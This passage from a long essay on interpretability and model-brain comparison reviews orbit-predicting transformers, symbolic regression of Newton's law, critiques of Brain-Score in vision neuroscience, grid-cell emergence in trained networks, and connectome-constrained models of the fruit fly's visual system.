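The transformer's predictions follow no simple law of mass and distance, but it may not contain a separate law for each of the five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each one, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a search of this kind always returns some formula. If no short formula fits the predictions, the formula it returns will depend on chance features of the sample.

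The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the simple model received the masses and the transformer had to infer them from positions. A light planet's mass doesn't affect its orbit, since it cancels out. To partly allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which fixes everything in Newton's formula except the effect of distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, and the search returned F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is also wrong. The test on our solar system is the most convincing, because the researchers had rescaled its forces so that the masses no longer mattered.

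A smaller experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had learned as much about the board as their training required. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that deep networks typically learn this way, often capturing real regularities in locally reliable fragments but seldom unifying them into a few reusable principles. The orbit network fits this description. It is also strong evidence for premise 3, that training does not determine which solution a network learns, because Newton's law generated every training example and the network still reached its predictions by another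 route.

### Two steps to Newton's law

Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had recovered the law from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used 30 years of half-hourly positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The positions came from a NASA service that computes them by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so they were much less noisy than direct telescope measurements.

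The first step was to train a graph network, which represents each of the 31 bodies as a node and links every pair of nodes. For each pair, a small neural network takes in the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector. The program adds up the vectors at each body and divides the sum by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the small network and the 31 numbers until the accelerations match the data. Since acceleration equals force divided by mass, the vector acts as a force and the number as a mass. The program also makes the vectors on the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires.

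The second step was symbolic regression on the small network alone. Lemos and colleagues took 500 of its inputs and outputs and searched for a formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They scored each candidate by how much accuracy it gained for the complexity it added. After more than a hundred million candidates, the best was

**F** = −G × M₁ × M₂ × **r** / r³

Here **r** is the vector from one body to the other. Its length is r, so dividing **r** by r³ gives a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance. This is Newton's law, and the search also found a value of G close to the true one.

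The network helped by dividing the problem into smaller ones. Computers have searched for formulas since the BACON programs of the 1970s and 1980s, which looked for ratios and products of measured quantities that stayed constant (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). But the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), which introduced the two-step method, argues that searching the raw data directly is intractable for problems like these. A neural network can improve through small adjustments to its parameters, and once it has isolated the force between two bodies, the search only has to find a formula for that force.

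Fitting the network also gave estimates of the masses, with an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies that have little effect on the motion of others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months, whereas the formula with the refitted masses did as well over three years as Newton's law with the correct masses. The model that people could understand was also the more accurate one, so Chirimuuta's trade-off does not hold for planets, though she never claimed that it covered them.

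However, the researchers had built most of the answer into the method. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, obey Newton's second and third laws, and don't depend on the solar system's orientation. The network only had to learn how the force varies with mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not have worked without such assumptions. Because of these assumptions, the researchers also knew what the small network was for before they trained it, unlike Green's imaginary historian, so its opacity did little harm.

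Human discoverers also needed assumptions. Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds*, an essay on machine learning in science, notes that he found it from just six data points, one per planet, and attributes this to strong prior beliefs. Tycho Brahe had collected the observations, but he believed the sun went round the Earth and could not explain them.

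### Changing the transformer

Vafa's transformer might have failed because of the way the researchers presented the orbits to it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the division of the coordinates into bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, random at first, so before training, neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues checked Vafa's network with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches some quantity of interest. The best sums accounted for only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a network needs accurate positions to calculate it. The bins were also coarse, at about 2.1 million km wide, which is roughly twice as far as the Earth falls towards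 the sun in a week.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun that always had the same mass. They supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not accumulate when the network had to continue from its own predictions. These networks predicted more accurately than networks that used bins, but Newton's law still did not appear. When the network received up to 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered 99.8% of the variation in the size and shape of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. The network seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have done.

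The researchers then cut the input to the two most recent positions, which are all that Newton's laws require. The probe recovered 99.9% of the variation in the force but only about 90% for the ellipse. At input lengths in between, the network shifted gradually from one solution to the other.

The networks with longer inputs also predicted better. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A researcher who chose among these networks by accuracy, as is usual, would have picked one that represented the force poorly. A network can therefore predict better while representing the mechanism worse, and more data or a larger network of the same kind would not obviously help.

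It is less clear that Liu and colleagues have produced a Newtonian network. They describe restricting the network to recent positions as a minimal assumption, but they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two. They also tested for the force with linear probes but did not check, as Vafa and colleagues had, whether the network would use it in a new task.

A quantity can be readable in a network without affecting the network's predictions, as Liao and Cao (2026) show in *The Objective Decides*. They trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and found that a linear probe could recover the pendulum's energy perfectly. They then replaced the energy value in the network's activity with one from a different swing. If the network had used the energy, its next prediction should have changed to match, but it hardly changed. They found the same in a network that predicted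 orbits. The result does not transfer directly to Liu's networks, because one can calculate a pendulum's next position without its energy, while a planet's next position depends on the force. But the same test would show whether Liu's networks use the force to make their predictions.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but changed the training. They gave a transformer almost identical to Vafa's a second task, such as reporting the planet's angular momentum. This is the planet's mass times its distance from the sun times its sideways speed, and it stays constant throughout an orbit. The second task improved the predicted orbits, even though the network didn't use the reported value to produce them. However, more accurate reports of these quantities did not always make the orbits more reliable over long periods. The researchers also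 had to calculate the correct values from the simulation and supply them during training, which requires already knowing which quantities matter.

### Ptolemy's circles

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares Vafa's transformer with Ptolemy's second-century astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can reproduce any closed path, so a good fit reveals little about why the planet moves as it does. The essay argues that Newton barely improved on the accuracy of this system, and that his real contribution was compression, since one law covered orbits, falling apples and tides.

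The essay's comparison of the transformer to Ptolemy skips Kepler, whose ellipses predicted the planets much better than epicycles did, decades before Newton explained them. Kepler is the better comparison, and the one Vafa and colleagues make. The essay also calls the transformer less principled than Ptolemy, who at least assumed perfect circles. But every learning method has an inductive bias, and the difficulty with the transformer is that nobody can say what its bias is.

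Ptolemy's system was also easier to learn from. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always ran parallel to the line from the Earth to the sun. Ptolemy's system did not explain why. Copernicus could, because those epicycles reproduce the Earth's yearly motion around the sun. Ptolemy's system was false, but astronomers could find this clue to a better one because the system had few parts and they knew what each part did.

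### What a law adds

Newton's law applies to objects beyond those used to find it. An object near the ground accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s². The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so its acceleration should be 60² = 3,600 times smaller, or about 0.0027 m/s², which matches the value calculated from its orbit. A network that predicts a planet's next position can't be applied to an apple. The law also connects positions to other quantities, which let Lemos and colleagues estimate the masses of planets and moons from their movements alone.

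The inflexibility of Newton's law of gravitation is useful too. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The law left them little room to adjust the calculation, so Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later used the same argument to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but there was no hidden planet, and the discrepancy arose because Newton's law is slightly wrong close to the sun. An astronomer using epicycles could have added another circle in both cases. Someone who retrained a flexible network on the new positions would probably also have fitted the discrepancy without noticing it.

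Researchers test models on orbits partly to prepare for subjects where nobody knows the law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics, "there seems to be a long way to go." In all the more successful attempts, researchers knew what they were looking for and used that knowledge to choose the network's structure, inputs or training. Neuroscientists can sometimes build measured wiring into a network instead, but they have no equivalent of Newton's law to check the result against. Most of them start by comparing a network's behavior with that of an animal or a person.

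## Object recognition and navigation: good predictions from different solutions

Neuroscientists can use a deep network trained only to label photographs to predict how neurons in a monkey's brain will respond to a picture. Many conclude that the network and the brain recognise objects in similar ways. However, Vafa's transformer also predicted well without solving the task the way its target did, so researchers need other evidence that the network and the brain are alike.

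### From photographs to neurons

When a monkey looks at an object, signals pass from V1, an area at the back of the brain, through V4 and other areas to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. IT neurons respond to much more complex features, and monkeys rely on these neurons to recognise objects.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared this pathway with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Cao and Yamins describe the usual method in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). Researchers build a network with about as many layers as the pathway has areas and train it, without any brain data, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Some other networks learn directly from recordings of V4 neurons.

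Nobody knows in advance which units correspond to which neurons, so the researchers need a mapping. They show the same images to the monkey and the network, choose one layer, and fit a formula for each neuron:

predicted response = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the activities of the layer's units. Linear regression finds the constant b and the weights w that make the formula best match the neuron's responses to some of the images. Researchers then test the formula on the rest. Suppose a layer has two units, and a neuron fires 7 times when their activities are (1, 0), 8 times at (0, 1) and 10 times at (1, 1). The formula 5 + 2u₁ + 3u₂ fits all three responses, and it predicts that the neuron will fire 12 times for a new image that produces activities of (2, 1).

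Layers near the top of these networks predicted IT neurons well, and middle layers predicted V4 neurons. Cao and Yamins point out that the networks predicted the neurons better than an ideal observer, a comparison model given the correct category of every object, so the predictions reflect more than the categories of the objects in the picture. But the fitted weights give the researchers a lot of leeway. No single unit has to behave like the neuron, because the regression can pick out whatever in the layer happens to vary with the neuron's response and ignore the rest.

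Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by combining many such tests. The tests measure how well each network predicts the activity of neurons in several visual areas, and how closely its labels match those that people and monkeys choose. Brain-Score's creators say it measures how similar a network is to "the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition".

### Matching for the wrong reasons

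In that description, better prediction is a sign of a more similar mechanism. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reject this inference in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two share no internal mechanism.

Marin Dujmović and colleagues showed how the same thing could happen with a network and a brain. They added a small patch of pixels to photographs, in a position that indicated the object's category, and networks trained on these images learned to rely on the patch. They compared the networks with IT by representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitted weights. This method measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images, then correlates the network's differences with the brain's.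 When categories that IT neurons respond to similarly had patches in nearby positions, a network that relied on the patch matched IT about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. In unpublished work, the same group found that scores from fitted linear mappings also rose sharply when the images contained the patch.

Real photographs don't have giveaway patches, so this experiment shows only that a high score is possible without a shared solution. But photographs do have features that occur together. An elephant's outline appears with its skin, for example, and a network could use either one to name the animal. If the network used skin and the brain used outline, their activity would still rise and fall together.

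Bowers and colleagues also object that Brain-Score relies on too little data. When they wrote, it had ranked over 200 networks, but its IT score was based on five studies with a total of three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110.

### Controlled experiments

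Researchers have to separate shape from texture to find out which one a network uses. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this by making images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People call this a cat. A standard network labelled it an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and its top three labels, which accounted for 99.9% of its confidence, did not include "cat". CORnet-S, which its creators had called the best current model of this part of the brain because of its Brain-Score, also relies mostly on texture.

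Differences in experience might explain this, since children see and handle objects for years while networks are trained only on labelled photographs. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues therefore trained a 50-layer network to rely on shape and then fixed the connections in 49 of its layers. They gave it new objects that it could classify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network used the other feature, whereas people used shape and could not learn some of the other features at all.

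Researchers can also check whether networks and people make mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 68% of images purely by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Bowers and colleagues report that, on photographs reduced to their edges, the kappa between people and the ten networks ranked highest on Brain-Score was only 0.17. For the two observers above, this would mean agreement on about 73% of images instead of the 68% expected by chance. Brain-Score included these edge images but averaged them with every other kind of image, so the failure was not visible in the ranking.

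The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* applies this standard to the claim that networks see as people do. A network that relies on textures and one that relies on shapes can both predict responses to ordinary photographs, so this success is weak evidence that either sees as people do. Her example of a better test uses objects made of a few joined lines. People who have learned one of these objects rarely accept a version in which a line has moved from above its neighbour to below it, but they often accept a version that changes more pixels and keeps the relations between the lines the same. Networks accept both, even after training on such relations.

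In a comment on Mayo's piece, Bowers said there had been some progress, including a Brain-Score competition for tests that make networks fail, but that journals still prefer papers that report similarities between networks and brains. Journals have rejected some of his own papers, so he isn't neutral, but any field with this preference would overestimate how similar networks and brains are.

### The commentaries

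The journal published the article with replies from other researchers, many of whom had built the networks it discussed. James DiCarlo and colleagues, who include creators of Brain-Score, asked what better model the critics had in mind. Others argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process images, which most psychological theories can't do. Tal Golan and colleagues added that controlled experiments depend on the experimenter's assumptions and may miss what makes vision hard in natural conditions.

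Bradley Love and Robert Mok replied more directly, describing an experiment in which Nicholas Sexton and Love replaced the activity of one layer of a network with brain activity recorded in response to the same image and converted by a linear mapping. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, which they took as evidence that the brain and the network represent images similarly. But accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one test and from about 58% to under 2% in another. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, answer that the result has the same weakness as the original predictions, because a mapping could convert the brain's shape signals into the network's texture signals.

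They also deny wanting to abandon deep networks, which several commentators had assumed they did. They complain that hardly anyone addressed their point about features that occur together. They call the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Their favoured counterexample is JIM, a 1992 network that recognises only simple line drawings. JIM represents objects as parts and the relations between them, and it accounts for people's sensitivity to these relations, which current networks do not.

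The critics are right that a model doesn't need to perform a realistic task to be useful. Psychologists learned something about reaction times from McClelland's crude network of leaky stages, which performed no such task. But JIM can't explain how people recognise an elephant in a photograph, which is a large part of what a theory of object recognition should explain. The failures of networks trained to label photographs also don't show that networks trained in other ways would fail. Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that networks that learned from images without labels reproduced human illusions about how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels did not. DiCarlo and colleagues reported that some networks now match people, to within the noise in the human data, on a test of overall shape that four earlier networks had failed.

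In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues suggest that modellers state which features of a network they attribute to the brain. If modellers claimed only that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, for example, the texture experiment would not count against them. But that claim is also disputed. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam used a more powerful brain-imaging design and didn't find the expected order of layers. Sexton and Love's experiment also casts doubt on the claim, because activity from early brain areas worked best when they fed it into a late layer.

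### Do more accurate networks still predict the brain better?

In the years after 2014, neuroscientists could hope to get better models of the brain simply by using the better image classifiers that engineers built. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, still describe a general pattern in which networks that perform their task better also predict neurons better. They show it for photographs, films, sounds and text.

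Their evidence for films is from 2025, but their evidence for photographs dates from 2014, when even the best classifiers made many more mistakes than today's. In the 2023 commentaries, Katherine Hermann and colleagues, as well as Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre, noted that the trend had recently reversed, with newer networks that were better at recognising objects doing worse on Brain-Score. Felix Wichmann and colleagues noted that a network trained on four billion images matched human behaviour much better, so the reversal may affect predictions of neural activity more than predictions of behaviour.

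These findings are compatible because a correlation across all networks, including very poor ones, can persist even if it has vanished or reversed among the best. A network that can barely recognise anything is still likely to be a poor model of IT, but further improvements in recognition no longer reliably produce better models of the brain.

### Link uncertainty

All this supports Emily Sullivan's argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, more than opacity, prevents people from understanding the world through deep networks. Link uncertainty is the lack of evidence that a model works as its target does.

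Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which involves no network. Two types of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but without evidence that people in a real city move for this reason, it can't explain why that city is segregated. If the model is run on a computer, the details of the code make no difference to what it explains.

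Sullivan compares three equally opaque networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but may partly track doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. The third predicts from photographs whether people are gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly picked which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation, although the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating profiles. Sullivan concludes that we can learn a good deal from the first network, less from the second, and almost nothing about the causes of sexual orientation from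 the third. Since the networks are equally opaque, opacity can't explain the difference.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but to show that opacity doesn't matter, she would have to compare an opaque model with a readable one while keeping the link constant. Also, most of the understanding in the skin cancer case came from dermatologists, who had it before anyone trained the network.

Object recognition supports Sullivan's view up to a point. Geirhos and colleagues changed the images and found that networks rely on texture, without having to decipher any connections. But if a future network passed every such test and stayed opaque, neuroscientists would be no better off than with the duplicate of a cat's brain. Sullivan does require some high-level knowledge of how a model works, such as how its makers trained it, which concedes that opacity can matter. Still, link uncertainty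 is the more urgent problem in vision today.

### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins give a reason to expect networks and brains to share solutions even though training doesn't require it. Under their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. Many different networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories when the objects appear at different angles, distances and positions. Two systems that can do the harder task, such as a monkey and a network, are therefore more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins compare this to evolution, which has produced similar fins in several unrelated lineages because the animals have to move through water.

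Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore has no more solutions than B, which they admit is a tautology. But a smaller set of solutions can still contain very different ones. For example, every number that satisfies x² = 4 also satisfies x² ≥ 4, so the equation is the harder condition. Its only solutions are 2 and −2, which are not close together. Whether the solutions to a hard visual task resemble each other is an empirical question. Cao and Yamins accept this, and also that some features of brains may be accidents of evolutionary history. Bowers and colleagues give the example of the human spine, which is prone to injury because it is a modified version of a spine for walking on four legs.

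Researchers can apply the principle and still test models severely. Cao and Yamins advise them to begin with difficult, realistic tasks, since a simplified task leaves too many solutions open, while Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments, often with simple images. These recommendations are compatible because the advice to use realistic tasks concerns training as much as testing. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, used carefully controlled images to test networks that had learned from natural photographs.

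Yamins and Nayebi have since formalized a version of the principle. They distinguish two ways two networks can match. In weak alignment, a linear mapping, plus a constant, converts the activity of one network's layer into the other's, much as in the comparisons with neurons. In strong alignment, individual units correspond, apart from a change of scale. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment among the units the task uses. In many networks, a unit's output stays at zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in proportion, so a graph of the output has a kink. A linear mapping can mix and stretch signals but can't remove a kink. If such mappings work both before and after the kinks are introduced, the kinks must coincide, which means the units must correspond.

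The theorem also gives a minimum:

share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units a network of that design needs to perform the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs 80, at least 80% must match. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still needs 80, the guaranteed minimum falls to 8%. The theorem therefore guarantees little about networks much larger than their task requires.

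Another theorem shows that if the outputs of two networks match up to a linear mapping, and neither network has redundant units, then their earlier layers must also match, with negligible exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for such minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether brains are minimal in this sense and whether learning avoids the exceptions.

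The theorem's condition on outputs is also much stricter than equal accuracy. A network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could label ordinary photographs identically even if their full outputs, which give a confidence level for every category, don't match. The theorem would then imply nothing about their earlier layers. So neuroscientists can't use it to infer that two systems share a solution just because both recognise objects well.

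### Grid cells

Navigation offers a clearer test of convergence, because some of the neurons involved have a distinctive pattern of activity. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For instance, an animal that has gone 3 metres east and 4 metres north can work out that it is 5 metres from where it started. If path integration has few solutions, networks that learn it should develop hexagonal patterns too.

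In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks on a navigation task and found units with grid patterns, though these were often square. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues found hexagonal ones. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that the patterns in Banino's network appeared only with dropout, a technique that randomly silences units during training. The paper's attempt to reproduce the result also required the original batch size of 10, the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment. With larger batches, far fewer grid units appeared. This dependence is a reason for caution, since neither setting has anything to do with navigation.

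Ben Sorscher and colleagues went further and explained why the hexagons appear. Their networks had to report their position through simulated place cells, each of which responds most strongly at one location. The response depended on the distance d from that location:

response = A × exp(−d² / 2σ₁²) − B × exp(−d² / 2σ₂²)

With σ₂ larger than σ₁ and suitable values of A and B, this gives a peak surrounded by a shallow dip. A network can reproduce such responses efficiently with wave-like patterns of one particular wavelength. The waves can run in any direction, so they can form stripes, squares or hexagons. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues' *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* and its successor, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, show that hexagons are favoured if units cannot have negative activity, just as neurons cannot have negative firing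 rates. The hexagonal grid is the sum of three sets of waves at 60° to one another.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this line of work by training large numbers of networks with different settings and different ways of reporting position. The networks almost always learned path integration, but they almost never developed grid units unless the researchers had chosen and finely tuned the place-cell responses in a way that produced them. The units also lacked important properties of real grid cells. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete describes these requirements for the place-cell responses as very specific and "not physiological". Someone who didn't already know about grid cells would have been very unlikely to discover them this way. The researchers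 had used what they already knew to choose the set-up, much as Liu and colleagues restricted a transformer to two positions because they knew Newton's laws.

Sorscher and colleagues replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, with Nayebi and Yamins among the co-authors. Their theory had specified conditions for hexagonal patterns, including the peak with a surrounding dip and the constraint that activity can't be negative. Networks that don't meet those conditions should often fail to develop grids, so many of the failures are expected under the theory. Sorscher and colleagues also report that their trained networks fit recordings of real neurons significantly better than hand-designed models do.

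This answers the charge that the hexagons are a mysterious accident. But it doesn't justify inferring the cells from the task, because path integration alone allows many solutions and the hexagons depend largely on the added conditions. Other conditions can produce hexagons too. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained them by building in a different rule, under which a small step in any direction changes the network's activity by the same amount. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like units in networks trained on tasks that don't involve space. They take this as a sign that grids are a generally useful way to represent information, but it also makes finding grids in a network poor evidence about what they are for.

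The contravariance principle could still hold if path integration is too easy and harder navigation tasks would leave fewer solutions. But if researchers call a task hard only after seeing networks converge on the same solution, no result could count against the principle, so they need a way to measure difficulty beforehand. Yamins and Nayebi's m, the number of units a task requires, is a step toward such a measure, though finding it means showing that fewer units would not be enough.

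Researchers have still learned from the many networks they trained by comparing which assumptions produce which features. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 review, explains that requiring an efficient code for position can produce hexagons without path integration, but the hexagons of different cells then point in different directions. When the network must also integrate its path, they line up, as they do in the brain. This plausibly explains what each requirement contributes, but important differences remain. Real grid cells come in several groups with different spacings, while many of the networks produce only one group. In hand-built models, cells that respond to both position and direction of movement shift the grid pattern as the animal moves, and according to the review, no trained network has reproduced this mechanism.

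When a task can be solved in several ways, researchers can rule some out by building measurements of the brain into their models. For the fruit fly's visual system, they can use a map of the connections between its neurons.

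## The fly's visual system: measured wiring as a constraint

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses, or contacts, between them. To make one, researchers image the tissue in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope and trace every cell from layer to layer. The map shows which cells contact each other and at how many points. It doesn't show how strong a contact is, how quickly a cell reacts, or what it does when the animal sees something. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, therefore describes a simulation built from such a map as a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain.

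In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to fill in what the wiring map leaves out. The contravariance principle relies on a hard task to rule out wrong solutions. Lappalainen and colleagues also ruled them out directly, by allowing only connections that the fly has.

### One unit for every cell

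A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and behind each one lies a column of cells with almost the same types and connections as its neighbours. Lappalainen and colleagues merged data on 1,801 neurons from two earlier reconstructions into a standard pattern of connections among 64 cell types, then repeated the pattern across 721 columns. Every unit in the resulting network corresponds to a cell in the fly, although nobody had traced most of those cells individually.

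Each unit has a voltage V, which changes according to

τ × (rate of change of V) = −V + V_rest + Σ wⱼ × f(Vⱼ)

Here V_rest is the voltage the cell settles at without input, and τ sets how slowly it reacts. The sum runs over the cells that contact it, and f passes on a cell's voltage when it is positive and gives zero otherwise. Cells that detect light also receive the brightness of the image. The strength of each connection is

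w = α × σ × N

N is the number of synapses, which comes from the connectome. σ is +1 if the connection excites the receiving cell and −1 if it inhibits it. The researchers inferred this sign mostly from the chemicals each cell type releases. Only α, the strength of a single synapse, comes from training, and it is the same for every pair of cells of the same two types. Suppose an Mi1 cell makes ten synapses on one T4 cell and five on another. If training sets α to 0.02, the connection strengths are 0.2 and 0.1. Training can raise or lower both, but it can't change their ratio, turn excitation into inhibition, or add a connection missing from the connectome.

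The training task was to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small second network, the decoder, turned the activity of 34 cell types into these estimates. It received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by comparing frames, and the fly network had to do that. Training used no recordings of neurons.

### Size and freedom

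The network has 45,669 cells and 1,513,231 connections, but only 734 free parameters: 604 synapse strengths, 65 values of τ and 65 of V_rest. There are 65 values of each because Lappalainen and colleagues modelled one of the 64 cell types in two parts. They also calculated how many parameters they would have had to learn with fewer restrictions.

| Restrictions, each added to those above it | Free parameters |
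|---|---|
| None: any cell may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Cells of the same type are alike in every column | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach at most five columns | 384,605 |
| Only pairs of types that connect in the fly may connect | about 55,000 |
| Synapse counts set the relative strengths | 734 |

The fly network is large but leaves training little freedom, whereas the one-parameter formula is small but can be fitted very freely. A model's size makes it hard to examine as a whole, but a good fit is less informative when training had more freedom to produce it.

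The biggest reduction in parameters in the table comes from treating all cells of a type alike. This is reasonable for such a regular eye, but convolutional networks do much the same without any map of a brain. The wiring accounts for most of the remaining reduction. The total excludes the decoder. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), a series of stress tests on the trained networks, reports that the decoder has 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as the fly network.

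### Comparison with recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. One comparison tested whether the copies predicted if a cell responds more strongly when light gets brighter or darker. Experimenters had established this for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the 50 copies was right for all 32, and the copy that performed best on the training task was right for 30.

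Another concerned the cell types T4 and T5, the first in the fly's visual pathway to respond to motion in a particular direction. T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The networks correctly predicted this difference between T4 and T5, and that the main cells feeding them have no preferred direction.

The best-performing copies detected motion in the way experiments on flies had suggested. For example, T4c, the subtype of T4 that prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the image and slower inhibition from above. A bright edge moving upwards reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel much of the excitation.

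The researchers then removed the constraints one at a time. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the free parameters still predicted whether cells prefer brightening or darkening, but predicted preferred directions poorly. The result of 32 out of 32 is therefore mostly evidence about the wiring, not the training. This makes sense because every inhibitory connection on the way from the eye turns a rise in activity into a fall, so which connections are inhibitory largely determines which change a cell prefers.

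The networks needed both training on the task and a detailed wiring map to predict direction tuning correctly. Trained networks built only from the connections between cell types, without those between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly. Trained networks that included the connections between individual cells but not the synapse counts correctly predicted that T4 and T5 respond selectively to direction, but not which direction each subtype prefers.

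Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) report in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* that networks with the same wiring give different predictions for single neurons after training on different tasks. Nishiura (2025) trained the fly network to predict what it would see next instead of how the image was moving. Its T4 and T5 cells became only partly selective for direction, and subtypes that prefer different directions in the fly did not separate.

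Dhawan showed the networks a stationary pattern of repeated gradients from dark to light. Flies turn in response to this pattern as though it were moving, and the response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 copies would report motion in the fly's direction and switch direction when the gradients were reversed, but none did both. One possible reason is that training penalised the networks for reporting motion where there was none, evidently more strictly than evolution penalised flies. Dhawan did not test this explanation.

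### Fifty copies, three answers

All 50 copies had the same wiring and the same task, but individual cells behaved differently from copy to copy. *From Connectome to Computation*, Lappalainen's doctoral thesis, gives this variation as the reason for training so many. The copies fell into three groups for T4c, which preferred upward motion in one group, as it does in the fly, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in the third.

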